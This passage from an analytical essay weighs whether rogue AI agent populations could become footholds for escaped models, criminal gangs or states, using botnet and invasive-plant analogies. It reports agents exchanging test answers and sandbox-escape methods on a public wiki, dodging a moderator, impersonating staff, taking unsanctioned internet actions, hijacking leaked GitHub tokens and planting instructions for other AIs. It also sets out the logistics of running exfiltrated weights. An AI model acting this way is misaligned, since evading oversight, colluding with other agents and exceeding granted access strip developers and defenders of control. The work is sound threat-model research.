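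The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to tbreak. Willison (2026) explains in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that they seem to have been working on a test of web research. OpenAI had therefore given them controlled access to the web, but hadn't meant them to write anything there. The agents exchanged test answers, ways around their restrictions and ideas for attacking the wiki.

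Reports differ on the scale and duration of the activity. Reuters gives more than 15,000 edits, while ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* gives about 18,000 posts. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports 3,700 different names that agents gave themselves over six weeks, and Fortune (2026) gives a duration of roughly two months. The number of names isn't a reliable count of agents, since an agent could use more than one.

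A volunteer moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages one at a time, according to Business Today (2026). On 19 June, agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backup pages whose names began with "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach them last. The moderator was deleting messages and could do nothing about the supply of new agents from OpenAI's own runs, so this is a weaker example of a population holding out against a defender than it appears.

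The agents' link to OpenAI is fairly secure, but the details of what they did come from outside researchers who admit to gaps in their knowledge. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes the agents as "believed to be OpenAI's" but also says that OpenAI has acknowledged the German wiki. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page calls them "apparently linked" to the company and records that OpenAI disputed the word "hacking". OpenAI told Reuters that the activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. NDTV reports that the company also said it could not "meaningfully respond" to a report it hadn't been allowed to review.

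The link is much weaker for other websites. Volunteers have found likely agent activity on at least 14, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of these finds are only a handful of posts, and nobody has independently confirmed many of them. For most, the volunteers can't tell which company's agents were involved.

The way volunteers found those sites matters for premise 3. Within hours of the first report, an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, gave the report's data to his AI agent and told it to search elsewhere for the same odd names and repeated phrases. The agent found sites the report hadn't mentioned. A later actor could do the same, because agents that leave public notes for each other are easy to find once somebody knows their style. An actor built on the same model might already know it. A population that avoids public notes would be harder to find,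 but its members would also have more trouble helping one another.

Defenders can run the same search. The moderator spotted the agents nearly three months before the researchers did, but didn't realise what they were. A later actor would have had that long to use the board before anyone outside OpenAI understood it.

### A truce that broke down

Agents from different developers also came into contact during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge in a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

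One agent left public messages on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It added instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had left there. Later agents found and used them. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company's summary of AISI's technical findings, says that a Mythos agent had exposed its GitHub access token, which works much like a password, in a public post. Agents in separate runs found the token, took control of the account and used a shared repository as a message board.

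GPT-5.6 Sol found the GitHub token in another run. OpenAI (2026) confirms that Sol reused it and that another lab's agent had left it in public. Access had passed from an Anthropic model to an OpenAI model within four days, although neither company had arranged it. The agents were all attempting the same challenge and so searched in similar places, which probably made Sol much more likely to find the token than a stranger would have been.

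A Wall Street Journal guide to rogue AI behaviour, republished by Mint, describes the truce. One agent realised that another had piggybacked on its access to GitHub. The first agent left a text file proposing a shared etiquette so both could keep hacking. The arrangement worked for a while, then one agent locked the other out. Mint's version doesn't identify which agent did this or whether the two ran on different models. AISI's public summary describes the collaboration but not the lockout.

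One broken truce can't establish how models treat each other, but it suggests why the OpenAI agents got along better. They mostly shared information, and an agent that posts a finding still has it and may get something in return. Sharing an account is riskier, because either user can lock the other out by changing the password, and reckless behaviour by one may get both banned.

Even on OpenAI's board, agents got in each other's way when they shared infrastructure. They developed norms for managing it, using words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, but the norms sometimes broke down and the agents came into conflict. If copies of the same model with the same aim can come into conflict over a server, an escaped model and a group of fraudsters probably can too.

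### Share, evict or take over the agents

Suppose that a stolen cloud account has a 10% chance of being closed each week with one user and a 20% chance with two, so that it lasts an average of ten weeks with one user and five with two. A newcomer that shares the account equally with the agents already on it gets the equivalent of two and a half weeks of full use, while one that evicts them gets ten. With these made-up numbers, eviction gives the newcomer four times as much use, provided that the agents can't easily take the account back or expose the newcomer.

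Ordinary malware often removes its rivals. The Netsky worm of 2004 removed two competing worms from the computers it infected. Mirai, which took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers in 2016, killed other malware on them and closed the services competitors might use to get in. The sellers of malware installations were willing to put several customers' programs on one machine, but they were paid for each program and didn't bear the consequences.

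A newcomer that evicts the agents loses their supply of new assets. In the earlier example, agents steal 20 credentials a week, each of which works for two weeks on average, so they have about 40 at any time. If the newcomer seizes those 40 and the agents stop stealing, only about two will still work after six weeks. If the agents continue, it gets 20 new credentials every week. But if the agents have access to 520 organisations and keep it for six months on average, a newcomer that evicts them would still have access to about 413 after six weeks. A newcomer therefore has more reason to seize assets that last, and to cooperate in some way with the agents when assets expire quickly.

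The newcomer could also try to keep the agents and change whom they work for. If an agent copies only its instructions, anyone who breaks into its server can edit the text files that hold them. The agent would then keep opening and renewing accounts for the newcomer, who wouldn't have to gain its trust.

A later actor might need only persuasion. On the OpenAI board, some agents sought out others with little budget left and talked them into experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' chances of passing the test. The recruiters sometimes applied heavy pressure, and a number of agents did wreck their own runs. In the UK test, an agent tried to plant hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and obey them. AISI found no resulting harm, but a more capable model might be better at this. A later actor could take over the three hundred fraudsters' accounts by sending them a convincing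 message.

If a later actor could deceive agents with convincing messages, the police could do so just as easily, by posing as another agent and asking for a list of accounts. A population that learned to distrust strangers would be safer from both, so a later actor would need the power to take what it wanted without the agents' cooperation.

### Turla and other people's malware

Human hackers have taken over other hackers' footholds for years. The best-documented case is Turla, a Russian espionage group that Western governments link to the FSB security service.

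In January 2023, Mandiant described an operation that it attributed to a suspected Turla team. The operation relied on Andromeda, criminal malware common in the early 2010s. Police in several countries dismantled the Andromeda botnet at the end of 2017, but infected USB sticks stayed in circulation. In December 2021, somebody at a Ukrainian organisation plugged one in, and its malware tried to contact its old controllers at domains whose registrations had lapsed.

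Turla, a Russian spy group, re-registered at least three of these addresses, so the infected machines now connected to its servers. It used this access to profile victims, and in September 2022 it sent its own tools to the Ukrainian organisation and collected documents. Mandiant saw several infected machines connect but found Turla's tools at only one victim, which suggests that the group was very selective.

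Turla found these leftovers nearly five years after the takedown, in which the police had removed the people and the servers but hadn't cleaned every USB stick. The infected machines contacted whoever held the address, so Turla didn't need to find each one. They also ran whatever program the controller sent, so Turla could use them. The original criminals were long gone, so it didn't need anyone's trust.

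Microsoft reported the second case in December 2024. It said Turla had used infections by Amadey, another piece of criminal malware, to put its own back doors on devices connected with the Ukrainian military in March and April of that year. The criminals behind the infections mostly wanted to mine cryptocurrency. Microsoft couldn't tell whether Turla had paid to use Amadey as a service or had secretly got into the criminals' control panels.

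Turla appears to make a practice of this. Microsoft found that Turla had used the tools or infrastructure of at least six other hacking groups over seven years. British and American agencies reported in 2019 that it had scanned for back doors left by Iranian hackers. This shows that a capable human group will look for other people's footholds, and can do so across a language barrier and without the owners' consent.

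These cases are the strongest support for premise 3, but they support it better for later actors who are human than for AI ones. Turla had time, money and a short list of targets. An escaped model might have the skill, but its developer would be looking for it. Premise 4 covers whether a group as capable as Turla needed the help.

Rogue agents could have a weakness like Andromeda's. Agents still working for a vanished owner may keep checking an address or account for instructions, and whoever acquires it could send them new ones. Unlike Andromeda, the agents might notice that the new instructions were strange, but that isn't much protection if they are used to obeying whoever posts instructions. On DseWiki, agents discussed impersonating the site's moderators, and a security researcher quoted by NDTV said some agents signed posts as "OpenAIResearcher".

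Human groups may also use their own agents. Axios reports that Michael Dalton, a researcher at OpenAI, said we should expect criminals and spies to deliberately deploy collectives of hacking agents. A group with hundreds of agents could search for leftovers far more widely than Turla's staff could by hand.

### A fictional population that a stronger model replaces

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), a fictional scenario, comes closest to the foothold argument. It is an alternative version of *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast of AI development written as a story. In Ånestrand's version, rogue AIs start spreading in mid-2026 after a company publishes the weights of a capable model. By November there are about 100,000 of them. Around 70% try to earn money, 20% carry out cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous aims and 3% aim to cause destruction.

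In early 2027 a much stronger model, Agent-2, gets loose. China steals it, and both China and the United States deploy it for autonomous cyber operations. Some copies rent computers from cloud companies. One company notices the odd workloads, and either a rogue employee or the company itself extracts the weights and sells access on the dark web. Other people trick copies of Agent-2 into handing over their weights. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run the model. It soon replaces most of the existing rogue AIs, and the population grows to about a million.

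Ånestrand does not say whether Agent-2 inherited anything from the AIs it replaced. He describes no transfer of accounts, money or machines, and his story fits two explanations. One is inheritance, in which the owners of the old agents install the new model and keep everything else. The other is displacement, in which new agents start from scratch, do better at getting money and computers, and crowd the old ones out. Displacement would have happened in much the same way if the 100,000 old agents had never existed.

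Even if each of the 100,000 old agents passed its computer to one copy of Agent-2, the other 900,000 of the million copies would have had to get computers elsewhere. Fewer than 100,000 computers would really be passed on, because Agent-2 is very large and many machines that could run the older model couldn't run it.

Later in the story, an even more capable model called Agent-4 escapes from its developer. A large rogue population already exists by then, so the situation is almost exactly the one in the foothold argument. But Ånestrand's summary attributes the escape to Agent-4's careful planning and mentions no help from the rogue AIs.

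The first explanation of Agent-2's spread does point to a possibility that none of the four routes covers. The three hundred fraudsters reach their model over the internet, so they could switch to a stronger one as soon as it became available. The population would then itself be the later actor. It would keep its accounts, money and year of ordinary-looking history, and no outsider would have to find, pay or overpower it.

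## Whether the foothold makes a difference

The strongest objection to premise 4 is the self-sufficiency objection, which holds that later actors may not need the foothold. Even if the three hundred agents lasted a year and passed all their working accounts to an escaped model, they could still make no difference, because the model might have got the same things without them. A model capable enough to be dangerous is probably capable enough to find its own computers and money. Human groups don't obviously need rogue agents either, since they can already rent infected machines and download powerful models.

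*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting AI systems that escape control, describes a hypothetical case in which a frontier agent escapes a large laboratory without help from other rogue agents. The agent gets extra computing power by submitting requests that look legitimate. Over several weeks, it uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers. It later pays for more computing power with cryptocurrency it earned by reporting software flaws. Because the case is invented, it shows only that an escape without a foothold can be described coherently.

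A foothold's *counterfactual value* is $V = p_1 - p_0$, where $p_1$ is the later actor's chance of success with the foothold and $p_0$ is its chance without it. Without the foothold, the actor would still have its own skills and could buy from any other supplier. At 2011 prices, for instance, a gang with $1,800 to spend could have bought 10,000 infected computers, so inheriting that many would hardly have changed its chances.

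### A simple model of set-up time

Resources take time to gather, and defenders may stop the later actor while it gathers them. Set-up here means everything between the actor's arrival and the point at which it could do serious harm. Assume that defenders stop actors at a constant rate of 10% a week for as long as set-up lasts. If set-up takes $T$ weeks, the chance of finishing it is

$$e^{-0.1T}.$$

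The numbers below are only illustrative, since nobody has measured set-up times or stopping rates for actors like these. Assume that each week of set-up multiplies an actor's chance of finishing before someone stops it by about 0.905. An actor that needs one week then finishes about 90% of the time, while one that needs ten weeks finishes about 37% of the time.

| Later actor | Set-up alone | Set-up with the foothold | Chance alone | Chance with the foothold | Counterfactual value |
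|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 200 weeks | 50 weeks | Nearly 0% | 0.7% | 0.7 points |
| Middling | 20 weeks | 5 weeks | 14% | 61% | 47 points |
| Strong | 1 week | Half a week | 90% | 95% | 5 points |

The foothold saves the weak actor 150 weeks, far more than it saves the others, but the weak actor still has to survive for almost a year and nearly always fails. The strong actor would probably have finished without the foothold. Only the middling actor's time at risk is long enough that it usually fails alone but short enough that it usually succeeds with a faster set-up.

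The table slightly understates the possible gain for the strong actor, because it only halves that actor's set-up time while cutting the others' by three quarters. Even so, if help made the strong actor four times as fast too, its chance would rise to 98%, a gain of only 7 points. The largest possible gain from a fourfold speed-up is 47 points, for an actor that would take about 18 weeks to set up unaided. The middling actor in the table is therefore close to the best case for the foothold argument.

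Which actors are in the middle also depends on the defenders, because only the product of the stopping rate and the set-up time affects the result. If defenders stopped actors at 1% a week instead of 10%, the weak actor's chance would rise from 14% to 61%. If they took only a week on average to stop an actor, the strong actor's chance would rise from 37% to 61%. Even a very capable model could therefore gain a lot from a foothold if defenders were fast enough.

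Finding the foothold also takes time. If an actor stops gathering its own resources while it looks for the three hundred agents, the search adds to its set-up time. The foothold still saves the middling actor time if the search takes less than 15 weeks, and the strong actor if it takes less than three and a half days.

The formula covers only one attempt, so it overstates the value of a foothold to anyone who can try again. A gang that loses its servers can usually start over unless the police arrest its members. With five independent attempts and no foothold, the middling actor would succeed at least once 52% of the time. If a foothold sped up only the first of those attempts, the figure would be 78%, a gain of 26 points, compared with 47 for an actor with a single attempt.

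### If defenders are watching

So far we have assumed that using the foothold does not make the actor easier to catch. That assumption is generous, because the agents have spent a year committing fraud and investigators may already be watching some of their accounts.

If the stopping rate doubles to 20% a week for an actor that uses the foothold, the middling actor still finishes 37% of the time, compared with 14% alone. At 40% a week the foothold makes no difference to its chance of finishing, and at 60% that chance falls to 5%, so it would have done better alone. For the strong actor, the foothold stops helping at only 20%, and at 40% it lowers the chance of finishing from 90% to 82%. In general, a foothold that makes set-up four times as fast helps only if it makes the actor less than four times as easy to catch.

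The foothold could also be a trap. Police might control one of the agents' servers and be ready to act as soon as a newcomer logs in. If walking into a trap ends the attempt, the middling actor should still take the offer when the chance of a trap is up to 78%, while the strong actor should refuse if it is above about 5%. A capable model that reasoned this way would probably avoid three hundred agents committing conspicuous fraud.

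Defenders could plant fake footholds, which would work best against strong, careful actors, the ones that need footholds least. If one in ten footholds were fake, such an actor would have reason to avoid them all, but a middling actor would hardly be deterred.

### How far behind open-weight models are

A human group's set-up time depends partly on how good a model it can run without a provider watching. To run a model unwatched, the group needs an open-weight one, and the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones.

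AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3. He used a different set of tests, so his higher figure doesn't mean the gap has widened.

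The gap is smaller for general ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average at about three months in October 2025 and four months since January 2026. Epoch AI compares the recent gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also gives a reason the private results might exaggerate the gap: testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies that may serve them badly.

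Government testers also found a substantial gap. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, then tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was well behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

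For a gang, whether a model is good enough to attack ordinary companies matters more than whether it is behind the frontier, and GLM-5.3 probably is good enough. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) without human help. Anthropic, where the researchers work, had announced the first model able to do this only five months earlier. The paper also reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests.

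Anthropic competes with Zhipu AI, which makes GLM-5.3, so it has a commercial reason to call the model unsafe. But the government testers had a similar experience with Kimi K3, which The Decoder says helped with attacks without objecting. AISI also says safeguards did little to hinder its tests of open-weight models.

The cost is also low. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of reporting by WIRED, describes tests by the evaluation company Vals on two simulated corporate networks. A DeepSeek model met 73% of the goals at $2 to $3 per attempt, while a restricted OpenAI model met 81% at $17 to $46. The difference in goals met was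 larger in the harder network, where the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 and the DeepSeek model met 21.

### A criminal gang

Better open-weight models can both raise and lower the value of a foothold to a gang. Suppose that, as the models improve, a gang's unaided set-up time falls from 200 weeks to 20 and then to one, as in the three rows of the table. The value of the foothold first rises from 0.7 points to 47, because the gang becomes skilled enough to use what it inherits, and then falls to 5, because the gang becomes skilled enough to do without it.

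No one knows where most gangs are on this path. Skilled ransomware groups managed without AI for years, so they may already be near the end of it. A group of teenagers with a downloaded model and stolen credit cards could easily be in the middle. The lag between open and closed models delays a gang's progress by some months but doesn't stop it.

Computers are probably the least valuable thing the three hundred agents might hold for a gang. The gang can buy infected machines cheaply, and it can rent servers to run an open-weight model or pay a company that already hosts one. Access to particular organisations is harder to buy or replace. A better model can help a gang break into a hospital's network, but it can't immediately give the gang access that has gone undetected for six months. If the agents already have such access, the gang would save that time.

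However, if the police removed the three hundred agents, a gang that had planned to buy access from them could get similar access from other criminals. Removing the agents would raise the price of access a little or delay the attack by a few days. It would make a larger difference if the population supplied a big part of the market, as Emotet did, but three hundred agents would not supply that much.

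A difference in the chance of success can also miss part of the harm. Suppose a gang would successfully attack ten hospitals without a foothold and forty with one. Its chance of a successful attack is 100% in both cases, so $V$ is zero even though thirty more hospitals lose their computers. For crimes that vary in size, a better measure is the expected harm with the foothold minus the expected harm without it. Emotet probably made this kind of difference to the Ryuk ransomware group, which could have attacked somebody without it, but perhaps not as many large organisations.

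### A state with its own hackers

A government can pay for its own data centres and doesn't need the half a million dollars a rogue AI has saved. Some governments may already be using AI agents. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) refers to reports that suspected Chinese actors had used autonomous hacking tools against several government organisations in an Asian country by mid-August. Booz Allen is a consultancy that does a lot of cybersecurity work for the American government, and its report recommends more spending on such work, so this is weak evidence about how well the tools performed. But few people doubt that a large state can set up a hacking operation without help from rogue AIs.

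Turla, the Russian espionage group, keeps using other hackers' footholds, which is odd if a state is a strong actor that shouldn't need them. One explanation is that the footholds cost it very little. In the Andromeda case, it only had to pay for a few expired domain names. Even a one-percentage-point improvement in its chances would justify that price, so Turla's repeated use of footholds doesn't prove that they were worth much to it.

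Another explanation is that spies have to stay hidden long after they have finished setting up. Suppose they have to go unnoticed for 20 weeks to collect what they want. At a stopping rate of 10% a week, they succeed 14% of the time. If working through computers that criminals have already infected halves the rate, because defenders mistake the spies for ordinary thieves, their chance of success rises to 37%. The foothold adds 23 points even though it saves the spies no time.

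A highly skilled state with a long mission can therefore fall in the middle of the model. It would value the agents' cover, and any access they had to the organisations it was spying on, much more than their computers or money. It would still usually have alternatives, since hundreds of other threat groups already hide behind commercial proxy networks.

### An escaped model with nowhere to run

An exfiltrated frontier model looks like the clearest case of a strong actor. In late 2026, AISI asked three OpenAI models to break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's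 median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

If a model can break into a hardened network in less than a day, a set-up time of one week doesn't seem absurd. But AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and no human or AI defenders responded to their attacks. A mistake in the network's router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who called the result a significant step up but warned against treating it as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. An escaped model would face such a team at its developer, and perhaps several more at cloud companies and intelligence agencies.

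Supporters of the foothold argument can reply that an escaped AI is at its weakest just after it escapes, when it has no resources and its developer is looking for it. In the set-up model, the search makes the stopping rate much higher. If defenders take only a week on average to stop an actor, halving a one-week set-up raises the actor's chance of finishing it by 24 percentage points instead of 5. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the three hundred agents have something that would halve the set-up.

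Hardware is the main requirement for running the model. Tunguz (2026), an investor, puts the open-weight Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, a model of that size would fill the memory of 35 data-centre GPUs with 80 GB each. Running it would therefore take five eight-GPU servers, which would cost $2,880 a day at the $3 per GPU per hour assumed earlier. The best closed models could be larger or smaller.

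The three hundred agents probably couldn't supply this from the accounts they already use. If they rent access to a hosted model, as instruction-copying agents do, their own servers may have no GPUs. Even if 35 of them each had an account that could start one GPU, those GPUs would be in different buildings, perhaps on different continents, and the model would run very slowly for the same reason it would on a botnet. To run at a useful speed, the model needs GPUs with fast connections between them, which usually means one customer with a large allowance from one provider.

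The agents' savings would be more useful. The $109,500 they would save at a dollar a day each would pay for the five servers for 38 days, and the $499,200 from the blogging example would pay for 173 days. Either would cover the period in which the model has no income. The model would still have to find a provider willing to rent it the servers, which might be difficult. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing to produce it. But Hyperbolic, a cloud company that accepts cryptocurrency and has a payment system meant for AI agents, claims to have hundreds of data-centre GPUs for rent. The model could also target university computing centres, which have many GPUs and often have weaker security than companies.

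An escaping model may also be able to find somewhere to run before it leaves. A file of weights does nothing until somebody loads it onto a machine and starts it, but a model planning its escape is already running on its developer's computers, so it can look for outside servers before it copies anything. The model in *Signals in the Noise* does roughly this. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside leading AI companies in early 2026 plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This falls far short of escaping with the weights, but it suggests that a model might be able to do some of its preparation before anyone is looking for it.

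The reply works better when the developer interrupts the escape. Suppose a model has copied its weights to a storage account but hasn't yet found servers to run them. The developer notices and shuts down every copy running in the laboratory. The weights are still in the storage account, but no running copy is left to rent a server, steal a password or look for the three hundred agents. On its own, the model now has almost no chance of success. If the agents found the weights and ran them, the foothold would account for nearly all of the model's chance of success.

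Agents can do some of this already. In tests by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 usually managed to get another company's model running on a machine it had broken into. However, that model fits on two GPUs, and the researchers told Opus to install it. The three hundred agents would have to come across the weights, realise what they were, have access to dozens of linked GPUs and choose to use them to run an unfamiliar model. A human thief who found the same storage account would need only the GPUs and a reason to use them, and could rent them under a real name.

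## How often quiet populations later turn harmful

Turla's reuse of Andromeda infections shows that a more dangerous actor can take over a dormant foothold, but not how often this happens. The three hundred agents need urgent attention if half of all quiet populations turn harmful, but are mostly a fraud problem if only one in ten thousand does. Nobody has a long-lived rogue AI population to study, so the best evidence comes from botnets that did little for years, and from plants and animals that stayed rare for decades after people introduced them.

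People write about a botnet or a weed when it causes trouble and seldom about one that never does, so both records are skewed toward harmful cases. Suppose there are 1,000 quiet populations, of which 20 turn harmful. Researchers write up all 20, but only 10 of the 980 that stay quiet. Someone who read all 30 cases would conclude that two thirds of quiet populations turn harmful, when the true figure is 2%.

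The botnet record also tends to understate how often quiet populations turn harmful, because a spy who takes over an old botnet will try to keep it looking idle. Some botnets that seem quiet may already have changed hands.

### Conficker

The selection problem affects the Conficker worm less, because it became famous for its size before it had done much harm. In October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent fix for a flaw that let attackers run programs on Windows computers over a network. Conficker began using the flaw to spread about four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites an estimate that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January 2009. By then a second version was also spreading through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite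 being nearly 10 years old* reports that up to 15 million machines were infected in 2008.

Every day, each machine infected with Conficker tried to contact 250 internet domains for instructions, and the list changed daily. Defenders had to block all 250, because the worm's creators could control the machines by registering any one of them. In early 2009 Microsoft, antivirus companies, academics and the organisations that run the domain name system formed the Conficker Working Group to block the domains. The group made a few mistakes, which let the creators update nearly a million machines to a version that generated 50,000 domains a day. The group then had less than three weeks to get more than 100 countries to cooperate in blocking the new domains, and it largely succeeded.

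In April 2009, Conficker's creators used some of the infected machines to sell a fake antivirus program for $50 to $100. Many experts had feared an attack on the internet's infrastructure. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) say in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* that close to a million people bought the program. In 2011, the FBI and foreign police arrested several people connected with the $72 million fraud ring behind it.

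After that, the Conficker botnet did almost nothing. About a year later, it still had nearly 6.5 million computers, according to a Symantec executive quoted in eWEEK's *Conficker*. At the time, a botnet called Rustock was sending about a third of the world's spam from roughly 2 million computers.

The infections lasted much longer than the authors' control. Asghari and colleagues studied the logs of servers that defenders had set up at the blocked domains, which recorded infected machines as they asked for instructions. The number of infected machines peaked around the end of 2010, more than a year and a half after the fake antivirus campaign, because the worm didn't need instructions to spread. It then fell by a median of about 0.9% a week across 62 countries, or

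$$1 - e^{-0.009 \times 52} \approx 37\%$$

a year. At that rate the population takes about 18 months to halve. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the defenders had cut the authors off, and national clean-up programmes had made no visible difference to the rate.

Old worms still infect some industrial networks. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026), a post by a security specialist, describes networks where it is not unusual to find 10 to 70 different worms. The infected computers are often too old for modern security software and too important to switch off.

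So a foothold of several million machines can last for years without a catastrophe. Conficker's creators did little with it, and the Rendon Group says their intentions remain unclear. The Working Group's members regard keeping the creators from controlling the botnet as their biggest success. If they are right, defenders contained the foothold without removing it. The creators may also have stopped because they had made their money and Microsoft was offering $250,000 for information about them. Either way, Conficker is weak evidence about what would happen to a large foothold if nobody tried to contain it. It is also only one case, and its outcome would be unsurprising even if half of all such footholds led to catastrophe.

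The leftover Conficker machines did attract other criminals. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's addresses with those of GameOver Zeus, a later botnet, which they considered a more serious threat. About 15% of the GameOver Zeus addresses also appeared in the Conficker logs, or 6% when they matched the two day by day. The overlap probably arose because owners who had neglected their computers' security were exposed to both, rather than because Conficker let the newer malware in. If so, removing Conficker without fixing the underlying weaknesses would have done little to stop GameOver Zeus.

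### Botnets that stayed small or changed purpose

Mozi, a botnet of home routers and video recorders, appeared in 2019. It survived after someone used a kill switch on it in late 2023, though many people considered it finished. *MoZombie*, a 2026 study by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, counted an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. That is close to earlier averages, such as about 17,000 in 2022, although the methods differed.

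The Mozi botnet is probably the best real example of premise 1. Half of the infections lasted less than about ten hours, yet the number of infected devices stayed roughly level for months because those still infected kept infecting others. The researchers saw no new code or commands during the study, so no one appeared to be in charge. They warn that the original operators could revive the botnet, because the devices still follow their old instructions.

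The number of infections changed in a few countries. The most notable rise was in Pakistan, where infected addresses at one internet provider went from 4 to 1,014 after early September 2025. The malware was the same, so the researchers suspect that older, vulnerable devices had been added to the network.

The Sality botnet changed in a different way, by shrinking. It had been infecting computers since 2003, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. CircleID cites Europol as saying that the botnet gave its operator access to as many as a million machines at its peak. That number had fallen to a little over 15,000 by August 2026, when police and security companies disrupted the botnet.

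CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how Sality's operator made money with little effort. For the last eight years, Sality's main program had detected when victims copied a cryptocurrency address and replaced it with the operator's own, stealing at least $150,000 by CrowdStrike's estimate. The operator had other sources of income, but this amount is about what one would expect from a population at nuisance level.

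On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the operator of the Sality botnet used it to flood a Ukrainian web forum with traffic while people there were discussing the ongoing attack on Kharkiv. The same owner had found a new use for the same infected machines. The harm was small compared with the war, and Sality had attacked a website at least once before, in 2016. Still, a defender who knew only about the cryptocurrency thefts would have had little reason to expect the attack on the forum.

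To estimate how often quiet populations later turn harmful, someone would need to list dormant or abandoned botnets and find out what became of each. No such survey seems to exist. *Marked for Disruption* (2021) mentions a survey of 19 botnet takedowns between 2008 and 2014, but that survey is about what makes a takedown succeed and doesn't count how often newcomers later used what was left of the botnets.

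Some researchers have measured the opportunities for reuse. Defenders often redirect the domains they take down to "sinkholes", servers like those that logged Conficker's infected machines. The researchers found that some sinkholes had expired, so about 30,000 taken-down domains had passed to new owners, along with any traffic still going to them. But a new owner could be a spy, a speculator or another researcher, and most of them probably never sent a command to an infected machine.

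### Plants that stay rare for decades

Biologists have better data on introduced species. The *lag phase* is the years an introduced species stays rare or confined to a small area before spreading quickly.

*Mimosa pigra*, a thorny shrub from tropical America, is a well-documented example. It reached Darwin, in northern Australia, before 1891, probably through the botanic gardens. It was a minor local weed for decades, and a botanist who assessed it in 1930 could reasonably have called it harmless. In 1952 people noticed it outside the town, on the Adelaide River. Large floods in the 1970s carried its floating seed pods across floodplains where introduced water buffalo had eaten and trampled much of the native vegetation. By the end of the 1980s the shrub covered about 800 square kilometres.

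Robeck, Essl and colleagues (2024) carried out the largest study of lags, *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*. They used dried plant specimens from nine regions, including Australia, Britain, Japan and the United States, to estimate when each introduced species became more common. They adjusted for the total number of introduced plants collected each year, because collectors were busier in some years than others. They started with 12,538 histories, each covering one species in one region, and kept the 5,711 that had at least 15 usable specimens.

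A lag appeared in 35% of these histories. The lags lasted 40 years on average. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore in Britain, which first appears in the records in 1613. In Britain, 13% of the lags lasted more than a century.

The 35% is the share of reasonably well-recorded plants that started slowly and later spread faster. The foothold argument depends on a different figure, the share of currently rare plants that will spread later. The 35% doesn't measure this because the method counts a lag only if faster growth followed. A plant that arrived in 1850 and is still rare has no lag in this sense, and there may be too few specimens of it for the study to include it at all.

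A crude calculation shows how much this matters. Robeck and colleagues found 1,998 histories with a lag and left out 6,827. If all the omitted plants had stayed rare, the share of quiet plants that later spread would be

$$\frac{1{,}998}{1{,}998 + 6{,}827} \approx 23\%.$$

That isn't a real estimate, because some of the omitted plants may have spread but left too few usable specimens. The study also covered only plants that were already reproducing in the wild. Including garden plants that never escaped would make the share much smaller.

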